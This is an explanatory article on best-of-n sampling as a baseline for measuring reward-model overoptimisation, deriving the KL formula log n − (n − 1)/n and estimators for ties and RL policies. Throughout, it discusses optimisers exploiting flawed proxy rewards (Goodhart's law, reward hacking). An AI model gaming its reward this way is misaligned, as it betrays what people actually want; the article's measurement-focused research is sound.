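# Best-of-n sampling as a reference point for measuring reward overoptimisation

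## What is best-of-n sampling, and what is it a reference point for?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes n answers to one prompt, a second model scores them all, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Some papers call the method rejection sampling or reranking. When developers optimise a language model for a score that only approximates what people want, the score can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse. Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for studying how soon this happens and how much worse the answers get.

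### Policies and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding what they do. The base policy is the model before optimisation, though its developers have usually already fine-tuned it on examples written by people.

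Optimisation needs a score, and people are bad at giving one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to put consistent, fine-grained numbers on answers, so they asked for choices between answers instead. A reward model turns such choices back into numbers. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score, r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

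P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score does not change these probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), still presents this as the standard method.

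The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the proxy stands in for, which is human preference or, in many experiments, a cheaper substitute for it. The two often agree, but their disagreements are systematic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time. The larger reward model scored it higher than the original only 62.6% of the time, because the model was biased towards longer summaries.

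(Human preference can itself miss what matters. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Most of the literature on best-of-n sets this problem aside and takes the labellers' preference, or its substitute, as the truth.)

### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

A reward model that favours long answers does little harm until someone uses its scores to select answers. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may even be better on average, which could be how the model learned to favour length. But an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring answers, and eventually it finds some that score well because they are long. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea goes back to Charles Goodhart's 1975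 work on British monetary policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

Overoptimisation occurs when further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. It begins at the peak of the true reward. If the proxy predicts a gain of two points and people see a gain of one, the proxy has overestimated the gain, but this is not overoptimisation because the true reward still rose.

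Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human judges. They trained policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation helped, but with further optimisation, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in practice, where training reward keeps rising, so the run looks healthy, while downstream evaluation scores peak and then decline.

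### KL divergence

To draw that rise and fall, a researcher needs a horizontal axis, some measure of how far the optimisation has gone. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised policy π from the base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y from π, of log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The base policy gives the good one 10% of the time and the poor one 90%, and optimisation brings this to 50% each. The good answer is now five times as likely, and log 5 is 1.61. The poor answer is 0.56 times as likely, and log 0.56 is −0.59. The KL is the average of these logs, weighted by how often the optimised policy gives each answer: 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 nats. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, because the logarithm is natural. If optimisation had produced the good answer every time, the KL would be log 10, or 2.30 nats.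 The KL is zero if the policy is unchanged, and infinite if the policy gives an answer the base policy could never give.

KL depends on the order of the two policies. In the same example, measuring the old policy from the new one gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51. KL is therefore not strictly a distance, although papers in this field often call it one.

Researchers interpret the KL in two ways. One is as a measure of how much optimisation has been done. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explain this in an April 2022 post for OpenAI with a simple search procedure, which draws from the base policy until an answer falls into a chosen set and then keeps that answer. The KL of this procedure is minus the log of the probability that a single draw falls into the set. Reaching the good answer above every time takes ten draws on average and gives a KL of 2.30 nats. Each further nat corresponds to a target about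 2.7 times as rare.

In the other reading, the KL measures how much of the base model is left. A policy at a small KL mostly gives answers that the base policy would have given with fair probability, so it keeps most of the base model's fluency and knowledge. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this in one set of tasks, where labellers judged only the style of a text and closeness to the base policy had to keep it coherent and on topic. Closeness also helps keep the reward model's scores reliable, since they are most reliable on the kind of text it was trained on.

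Both readings are of the same quantity, but only the first needs an extra assumption. KL measures all movement away from the base policy, including movement unrelated to the reward.

### Two ways to optimise a reward model

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This produces a new distribution over answers, the best-of-n policy, which exists only as a procedure because the model's weights don't change. Stiennon and colleagues described it as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". The extra computation happens at each query instead, since best-of-64 requires writing and scoring 64 answers to deliver one. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so doubling every score, or rescaling the scores in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change which answer is chosen.

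Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, after which the model generates only one answer per query. The usual algorithm in this literature is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It samples a batch of answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely, and repeats the process with the updated policy. A clipping rule limits each round by removing the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%.

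Clipping only restrains the policy relative to where it stood a moment ago. Over many rounds it can still travel a long way from the base policy, so developers usually add a KL penalty and train on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the penalised term is exactly β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The training is expensive. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days of RL.

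### Why a baseline, and why this one

Suppose an RL run starts to overoptimise at 8 nats. The reward model may be weak, or the run may be badly tuned, and we can't tell which from the run alone. RL training has many settings to tune. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) listed fourteen in *WebGPT*, a project that taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser, and they also had to choose when to stop training. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the summarisation work, lists more than 20 implementation details as key.

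Even the KL penalty coefficient β, which is meant to control the distance from the base policy, does so only loosely. In the summarisation project, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 with the same reward model increased the policy's KL from 3.8 to 19.0 nats. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they instead adjusted β during training to hit a target KL.

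Best-of-n has one parameter, n. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, also affects the result, but it is part of the base policy. Because there is no learning rate or stopping point to choose, two laboratories with the same base policy, reward model and n will get the same policy. Tracing a whole curve also takes little compute, since one pool of answers per prompt serves for every n up to the size of the pool. By contrast, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which compared two RL algorithms on reward against KL, had to vary the KL penalty across training runs to spread the points along the KL axis.

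The idea of using best-of-n as a baseline developed over about two years, mostly at OpenAI. The 2020 summarisation paper used it partly as a quick way to get improved summaries for labellers to compare. In an appendix, the team also used it as a fixed method for optimising different proxies, running it up to n = 2048 on several reward models and on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human approval peaked sooner and at a lower level under ROUGE than under the reward models. The same appendix compared best-of-n with PPO and reported that at equal proxy reward people judged the two about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the base policy.

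Nakano and colleagues showed that best-of-n could compete with RL. Labellers preferred their largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, against 58% for the version trained with RL. They suggested that the difference might arise because RL requires tuning and best-of-n uses extra computing on each question, so the result doesn't settle which method is better. Their paper also contains the estimator of reward that later work adopted. Hilton and Gao's post for OpenAI then set out the mathematics and recommended best-of-n for empirical studies of Goodhart's law, because it performs reliably and is easy to analyse. Later in 2022, Gao and colleagues optimised against the same reward models with best-of-n and with PPO, and fitted a curve to each. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, whose labels would have cost too much.

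Best-of-n is therefore a baseline for two kinds of comparison. Researchers can compare it with RL on the same reward model, or use it to compare how much optimisation different reward models can withstand. The second use has become a routine test for new reward models. *APLOT* (2025) ran it on 300 prompts with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used 1,000 prompts and varied n from 1 to 405, which covers KLs from 0 to 5 nats. Of the three reward models compared in that test, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest proxy scores, but the gold model rated those selections lowest.

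### Two numbers at each n

A baseline plot of this kind needs the KL divergence and the true reward of the best-of-n policy at each n. When no two answers can tie, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 nats for n = 64. The true reward has no such formula because it depends on how the proxy and true rewards are related, so researchers estimate it from samples. The estimator from the WebGPT paper averages over every subset of n answers in a larger pool. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true reward it estimates.

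For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for the reward and a formula for the KL. They introduce the two in neighbouring sentences, which makes it easy to combine them by mistake into an "unbiased KL estimator". The KL needs no estimating as long as the formula holds. A policy trained with RL has no such formula, so its KL has to be estimated by averaging the log ratio over answers sampled from the policy. A plot of both methods therefore usually shows a calculated KL for best-of-n and an estimated one for RL.

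## How far does best-of-n move from the base policy?

Only the ranking of the n answers matters in best-of-n, so its KL formula can be derived from the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

### From rewards to quantiles

For a fixed prompt and reward model, let u(y) be the probability that a fresh draw from the base policy scores no higher than answer y. This is the answer's quantile under the base policy, so an answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base policy writes. If no two draws can tie, the quantile of a random draw is uniform on [0, 1], whatever the distribution of the proxy rewards. For example, a tenth of the draws land in the top tenth and another tenth in the tenth below it.

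The answer with the highest reward also has the highest quantile. Best-of-n therefore draws n independent uniform numbers and keeps the largest. All n of them fall below u with probability u^n, and the derivative of u^n is the density of the largest, n·u^(n−1). A single draw from the base policy has density 1 everywhere on the interval. Without ties each quantile belongs to just one answer, so the ratio of the two densities is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

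π_n(y)/π₀(y) = n·u(y)^(n−1),

where π_n is the best-of-n policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the policy in this form, as the base policy reweighted by a power of the quantile.

For n = 4 the ratio is 4u³. The very best answers become four times as likely, the median answer becomes half as likely, and the break-even point is at u = 0.63. For n = 64 the reweighting is much stronger. An answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely, but one at the 90th percentile becomes about one-twelfth as likely, even though the reward model still scores it highly. Everything below roughly the 94th percentile loses probability.

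### The formula

The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio over answers from the best-of-n policy. The log splits into two terms:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).

The average is over the winner's quantile, which has density n·u^(n−1), so it equals

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·log u du = [u^n·log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = −1/n.

We can also get this result without the integral. If u is uniform, −log u has the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that fails at random, with an average life of one year. The largest of n values of u corresponds to the first of n bulbs to fail, which happens after 1/n of a year on average.

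Putting −1/n into the first equation gives

KL(π_n ‖ π₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 1 this is zero, as it should be, since best-of-1 is the base policy.

| n | log n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 8,192 | 9.01 | 8.01 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

KL divergence from the base policy takes much less work to calculate for best-of-n than for a fine-tuned model. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports it for several fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and for a best-of-64 policy. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers had to sample 2,000 texts of 64 tokens each and compute their likelihood under both the fine-tuned and base models. For best-of-64, they only had to substitute n = 64 into the formula, which gives 3.17.

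### Why log n is about one nat too high

A natural first guess is that the KL divergence from the base policy is log n. Hilton and Gao explain this guess in their OpenAI post by saying that best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. A policy that drew only from the top 1/n, leaving the relative probabilities inside it unchanged, would make each of those answers n times as likely, so its KL would be exactly log n.

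Best-of-n is less selective than a policy that samples only from the top 1/n of the base policy's answers, so its KL divergence from the base policy is less than log n. All n draws miss the top 1/n with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is close to 37% unless n is very small. When they all miss, the winner comes from further down. Even inside the top 1/n, only an answer at the very top has its probability raised by the full factor of n. At quantile u, the factor is n·u^(n−1). The winner's quantile is typically about 1/n below the maximum, where this factor is smaller by a ratio of about e, or one nat. The exact average reduction is (n − 1)/n nats, which is 0.5 at n = 2 and 0.98 at n = 64, so log n − 1 approximates the KL divergence well enough for most purposes.

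### Why only n matters

The formula does not depend on the reward model or the prompt, because the derivation replaces each reward with its quantile, and the quantiles of the base policy's answers are uniform for every reward model and prompt. Gui and colleagues point out that the KL is therefore the same constant for every prompt, and so is its average over any set of prompts. An RL policy's KL can differ between prompts, since training may barely change its answers to one prompt and completely change its answers to another.

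The KL of a best-of-n policy measures how selective the procedure was, but only the true reward can show whether the selection was any good. For example, one reward model might prefer long answers, and a second might have the same scores multiplied by −1. Best-of-64 under either is 3.17 nats from the base policy, but the first shifts towards long answers and the second towards short ones. A reward model that assigned each possible answer a fixed random score would also produce 3.17 nats, and on average it would not improve the true reward.

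Best-of-n is well suited to comparing reward models because two reward models used with the same n and base policy give the same KL from that policy. Any difference in true reward therefore comes from which samples they select.

The formula measures distance from the distribution that supplied the n draws, which depends on the sampling temperature. If a researcher draws the best-of-n candidates at a low temperature but measures an RL policy against the same model at temperature 1, the two KLs are measured from different distributions, and comparing them can be misleading.

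### No answer becomes more than n times as likely

Since u is at most 1, the ratio n·u^(n−1) is at most n. An answer that the base policy gives once in a million draws can appear at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, however highly the reward model scores it. The bound also holds without the formula, even with ties and repeated answers, because an answer can only win if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in one draw.

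Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times more likely than it is under the base policy, but there is no limit on how much less likely it can make one. Under best-of-64, the median answer becomes less likely by a factor of more than 10^17, because it is selected only if the other 63 samples all score lower.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy, so its KL, which is the average log of that ratio, can never exceed log n. RL has no cap on the ratio, even at the same KL. If one in ten of an RL policy's answers were a billion times as likely as under the base policy, those answers would add only about 2.1 nats to its KL, which is less than the total KL of best-of-64. If the reward model badly overrates some very rare answers, RL may find them at a KL where best-of-n almost never would.

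### The cost of going further

Solving the formula for n shows that a KL of K nats requires about e^(K+1) samples, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by 2.7. Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats.

Stiennon and colleagues used n as large as 2,048, which gives 6.6 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that they are generally interested only in n below 1,000, or under 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, so a curve over 300 prompts would need 18 million answers. Reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples for a single prompt.

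RL routinely reaches such distances. To match the summarisation project's PPO policies at 3.8 and 19.0 nats, best-of-n would need about 120 and roughly 485 million samples respectively. RL can change the probability of every token, and the logs of those changes add up over the answer, whereas best-of-n can only select from complete answers that the base policy happens to produce. The summaries in that project had at most 48 tokens. If a policy writes 48 tokens that are each 1.5 times as likely as under the base policy, the log ratio for the whole summary is already 19.5 nats.

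Hilton and Gao call this the main limitation of best-of-n in their OpenAI post. In settings such as summarisation, they had typically been able to take RL to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and they hoped that better reward models and training would push this much further. So even in 2022, the point where the true objective began to fall was near the limit of what best-of-n could reach, and the progress they hoped for would move it past that limit. A best-of-n baseline is informative about the first few nats of optimisation, but beyond about ten, any comparison requires extrapolating a fitted curve.

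Long answers require many more samples if the KL budget is set per token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) studies answers of m tokens with a budget of δ nats per token. It sets n = e^(mδ), which keeps best-of-n within the budget because its KL is at most log n. At 0.05 nats per token, that means about 3.3 million samples for a 300-token answer and about 10^13 for a 600-token answer. The paper calls best-of-n computationally efficient, and it is simple to run, but it is hard to call efficient when n grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

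One way round the problem is to select more than once per answer. In blockwise best-of-n, the model writes n versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. The KLs of the successive stretches add up, so four rounds of best-of-16 can reach as much as 7.3 nats, for which ordinary best-of-n would need about 4,200 complete answers. Beirami and colleagues note that the blockwise method generally gets similar trade-offs between reward and KL with n ten times smaller. But it requires a scorer that can judge unfinished answers and a choice of block length, so it loses some of the simplicity that made best-of-n attractive as a baseline.

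### Where the formula comes from, and when it is exact

The formula appears in the 2020 summarisation paper by Stiennon and colleagues, who needed it for their comparison with PPO. They state it in one sentence, in a footnote to the appendix on best-of-n, with no derivation or conditions. Hilton and Gao's 2022 post for OpenAI added the condition that the base distribution must have no point masses, meaning that no single answer may have a positive probability. Later papers commonly cite the post for the result, and Gui and colleagues credit it in their own theorem.

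The formula is exact only if two draws never tie in score, either because they are the same answer or because different answers score the same. No language model strictly satisfies this, because answers are made of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so each possible answer has a nonzero probability and could be drawn twice. Gui and colleagues consider the assumption mild in practice, because a model can produce so many answers and each one is usually so improbable. That is reasonable for open-ended writing but much less so for a question with a one-word answer.

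Beirami and colleagues proved that when the condition fails, the formula gives an upper bound on the true KL. Their proof assumes that the model has finitely many possible answers and that the reward model scores each of them differently. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked from an earlier version of their paper and removed both assumptions.

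Mroueh's proof rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory: if the same operation is applied to two random quantities, the KL divergence between them cannot grow. The operation may itself involve chance. He starts with n independent exponential variables, the light-bulb lifetimes from above, and shows that the largest of them has a KL of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n from a single one. He then converts the exponentials into rewards with a function that never reverses their order, so the largest exponential becomes the largest reward. A second operation converts rewards back into answers. If several answers share a score, it picks one of them at random in the proportions that the base policy would. Neither conversion can increase the KL, so the best-of-n policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n from the base policy. (The same argument gives bounds for other measures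 of divergence.)

Equality holds if neither conversion loses information. In Mroueh's theorem, this means that each answer has its own score and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, which is again the no-ties case.

Information can get lost when the scorer adds fresh random noise every time it scores an answer. The noisy scores never tie, and the distribution of the highest of 64 is still 3.17 nats from that of a single noisy score. But the noise sometimes determines which answer is selected, so the distribution of answers moves less than the distribution of scores. If the scores were only noise, best-of-64 would return an ordinary draw from the base policy, and the KL between the two policies would be zero.

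Recent papers use both versions of the result. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists the expression as an upper bound and credits it to Beirami and colleagues and to Mroueh. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use it as an equation for one-token answers, explicitly assuming that independent draws almost surely have distinct rewards. Any error from treating the bound as an equation overstates the KL at which best-of-n reaches a given reward, which places it too far to the right on a reward–KL curve.

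## How is KL divergence estimated when the formula does not hold?

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n overstates the KL of best-of-n when draws repeat or tie, sometimes by several nats. It also does not apply to a policy trained with RL, which has no n, so researchers have to estimate that policy's KL from samples.

### Repeated answers and tied scores

A model asked for the capital of France may write exactly the same sentence in most of its draws. Suppose it does so 60% of the time, and the reward model ranks that sentence highest. Best-of-n can return the sentence at most 100% of the time, so it becomes at most 1.67 times as likely, however large n is. The KL divergence therefore can't exceed log 1.67, or 0.51 nats. The formula already gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, and its value keeps growing with n.

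Beirami and colleagues derived the exact probability of each answer. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base policy scores no higher than answer y (this is the quantile u from the derivation of the formula), and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if all n draws score no higher than y, but not all of them score lower. So

π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

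For example, a prompt might have three possible answers with base probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Their cumulative probabilities F are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-4 returns the worst answer with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.008, the middle one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 0.648, and the best one with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344. The definition of KL divergence gives 0.45 nats for these probabilities, while the formula gives 0.64.

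The derivation assumes that no two answers share a score. If some do, F^n − (F⁻)^n is the probability of the whole tied group. As long as best-of-n breaks ties at random, each member of the group gets a share in proportion to its base probability, so they all become more likely, or less likely, by the same factor. We can then compute the KL as if the group were a single answer. (A rule such as "take the shortest of the tied answers" is a further round of selection and raises the KL.)

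### Why the formula is an upper bound

In their proof, Beirami and colleagues lay the answers side by side on the interval from 0 to 1, from lowest to highest score. Answer y occupies the stretch from F⁻(y) to F(y), whose width is its base probability. Best-of-n is then equivalent to drawing n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and returning the answer whose stretch contains the largest.

The density of that largest number, n·u^(n−1), rises from left to right within each stretch. Each stretch holds only one answer, whose probability is multiplied by the average of the density over the stretch. The formula instead uses the varying density, as if each stretch held infinitely many distinct answers. KL adds up terms of the form t log t, and because this function is convex, replacing varying values of t with their average cannot increase the total. The exact KL is therefore at most log n −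 (n − 1)/n. The difference is negligible if every stretch is narrow but can be large if one is wide.

The paper's simplest example is a fair coin with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips are tails, which has probability 1/2^n. Heads can become at most twice as likely, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

| n | True KL for the coin (nats) | Formula (nats) |
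|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

### When the formula is accurate

The formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. That sum is the chance that two independent draws give the same answer, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. This bound is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer, so the formula is accurate if n²δ is far below 1. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats.

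This condition guarantees accuracy but is stricter than necessary. With 1,000 equally likely answers and n = 64, the bound allows an error of 8 nats, more than the formula's entire KL estimate, but the actual error is about 0.0002 nats. In Beirami and colleagues' plots for uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 answers, the true KL levelled off only once n was close to the number of answers.

The formula fails badly when n times the base probability of the selected answer is well above 1. If the highest-scoring answer has base probability ε, best-of-n selects it nearly every time once nε is large. The KL then levels off at log(1/ε) while the formula keeps rising with log n, so the gap between them grows roughly as log(nε).

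The true KL can also level off and later rise again as n grows. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible answers, in which the best has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common answers, and the KL is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. The KL stays near 1.41 until n is large enough for the rare answer to appear often among the samples, and then rises towards log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A researcher who saw only the flat part might conclude that increasing n further would not find a better answer.

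### A pass/fail reward

Ties are most common when the scorer only checks whether an answer is correct. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) calls RL with such verifiable rewards the dominant approach to improving reasoning in language models. A typical scorer extracts the final answer from a worked solution and compares it with the known one. Each solution gets one of only two scores, so solutions can tie even if the model never writes the same one twice.

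Suppose the base policy passes 10% of the time. Best-of-64 fails only if all 64 draws fail, which has probability 0.9^64 = 0.0012. Passing answers go from 10% to 99.88%, and failing ones from 90% to 0.12%, so

KL = 0.9988 × log(0.9988/0.1) + 0.0012 × log(0.0012/0.9) = 2.29 nats.

The formula gives 3.17. The true value also changes with the success rate:

| Base success rate | Best-of-64 success rate | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
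|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 2.29 | 3.17 |
| 5% | 96.2% | 2.73 | 3.17 |
| 1% | 47.4% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 0.20 | 3.17 |

Without ties, the KL is the same for every prompt, but with a pass/fail reward it depends on how hard each prompt is, so a researcher has to average it over the prompts. The KL is small on an easy prompt, because best-of-n has little to improve. It is also small on a very hard one, because all n draws usually fail and best-of-n returns an ordinary failure. At n = 64, the KL is at most about 2.7 nats for any success rate.

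### An estimator for repeated answers

For a pass/fail reward, the success rate is enough to compute the KL. For a general reward, F(y) is a sum over every possible answer that scores no higher than y, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But the model does give the base probability of any single answer. Beirami and colleagues built an estimator that needs only this probability, ε, for the answer that best-of-n selected:

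d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)^n] × log([1 − (1 − ε)^n]/ε).

The second part treats the selected answer as the best possible one, occupying the top stretch of width ε. The first part covers everything below that stretch, as if no answer there could repeat. For the coin at n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, and the true value is 0.46.

If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring answer the model can give, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL. A researcher can't be sure of having seen that answer, so the estimator uses the probability of the selected answer instead, and the proof no longer applies. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator is still an upper bound on average, and they found no exception in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. They proved that the estimator always lies between zero and the formula's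 value, so if the conjecture is true, the estimator's average is at least as close to the true KL as the formula is.

The estimate can vary a lot between batches of n draws, especially if a rare high-scoring answer appears in only some batches. Since each value at n = 64 lies between 0 and 3.17, the standard deviation is at most 1.6 nats, and averaging over 250 batches gives a standard error of at most about 0.1 nats. The paper claims that far fewer batches are enough, with the number growing only as the logarithm of the required precision. This doesn't follow from its bound on the standard deviation, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of batches.

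Beirami and colleagues tried the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, using four prompts that they describe as cherry-picked. For two prompts that left little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at n of about 20, while the estimator gave a much lower value, close to the proven upper bound. The reward in this test was the answer's log-probability under the model, so the most common answer also scored highest, and the top-scoring answer began to repeat among the samples at the smallest possible n. A second test, which rewarded short answers, showed similar trends. The tests show that the formula can fail on a real model at modest n, but not how often it does, because the four prompts were hand-picked.

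The estimator corrects for repeated answers but not for tied scores. In the pass/fail example, each worked solution has a tiny probability, so ε is close to zero and d_64(ε) is about 3.17, the same value the formula gives. Using 0.1, the probability of the whole passing group, instead gives the correct value of 2.29.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, give a newer estimate that can handle ties. They studied soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random, favouring those with higher rewards. A sharpness setting controls how strongly it favours them, and at infinite sharpness soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities, and they prove that its average is at least the KL of soft best-of-n. In a test with eight possible outputs, where they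 could compute the KL exactly, the estimate tracked it closely.

In the limit of ordinary best-of-n, the estimate reduces to log(n/k), where k is the number of draws that share the top score. For the pass/fail example, this averages 2.38 nats, slightly above the true value of 2.29. If no draws tie, k is always 1 and the estimate is log n, which is almost a nat too high at n = 64, so the formula is then the better bound.

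### What the error does to a comparison

When there are repeats or ties, the formula overstates the KL of best-of-n. As long as the reward is still rising with n, this makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. In the pass/fail example, best-of-64 passes 99.9% of the time at 2.29 nats, but the formula would plot it at 3.17. An RL policy that passed equally often at 2.8 nats would then look more efficient than best-of-64, even though it used more KL.

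For this reason, Beirami and colleagues describe published curves that rely on the formula as conservative. That is right for the proxy reward, which always rises with n, but not for the true reward once overoptimisation has begun. Shifting a falling curve to the right raises it at every KL, which makes best-of-n look better than it is and overoptimisation seem to start later than it does. For long answers with finely graded scores, the shift should be too small to matter.

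### Sampling until an answer is good enough

Beirami and colleagues prove that one KL estimator is unbiased, but for a different procedure, which they call rewind-and-repeat. It draws answers until one scores at least a chosen threshold and returns that one, whereas best-of-n draws a fixed number. This is the simple search that Hilton and Gao used to explain KL, with the reward defining which answers are acceptable.

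Its KL is therefore log(1/w), where w is the probability that a single draw meets the threshold. The researcher usually doesn't know w, but does know M, the number of draws it took to succeed. The unbiased estimate is the harmonic number

H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1),

which is zero if the first draw succeeds. To see why it works, note that the term 1/i appears in the sum only if the first i draws all fail, which has probability (1 − w)^i. The average of H_(M−1) is thus the sum of (1 − w)^i/i over all i, and this is the standard series for −log w.

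With w = 0.1, success on the first draw gives an estimate of 0, success on the tenth gives 2.83, and the long-run average is log 10, or 2.30. The log of the number of draws, log M, averages only about 1.86, even though M averages 10.

In *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) trace the theory behind this method to the mid-20th century. They used the method to fit simulations of human behaviour, where they needed the log of the probability that a simulation would reproduce a person's response. They report that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. The variance also stays bounded however small the probability is, and the standard deviation of H_(M−1) never exceeds 1.3 nats.

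An unbiased estimate requires a random stopping point. With a fixed number of draws, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the success rate w, and log w is not a polynomial, so no such estimator is unbiased for every w. Taking the log of a success rate measured on a fixed pool of answers therefore gives a biased KL estimate, although the bias shrinks as the pool grows. H_(M−1) can't be used for best-of-n, because n is fixed in advance and the returned answer doesn't have to meet a set threshold.

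### Estimating the KL of an RL policy

An RL policy is easier to measure than best-of-n in one respect. It is a language model, like the base policy, so a researcher can compute how likely any given answer is under each. What nobody can do is sum over all possible answers, so the researcher samples answers from the RL policy and averages

log π(y) − log π₀(y).

By the definition of KL, this average is unbiased.

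The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives a few lines of code that generate an answer, add up its tokens' log-probabilities under each model, and subtract one total from the other. Comparing the result with best-of-n requires the sum over tokens, not the average. If a policy averages a KL of 0.02 nats per token over a 300-token answer, the value to compare with the best-of-n formula is 6 nats.

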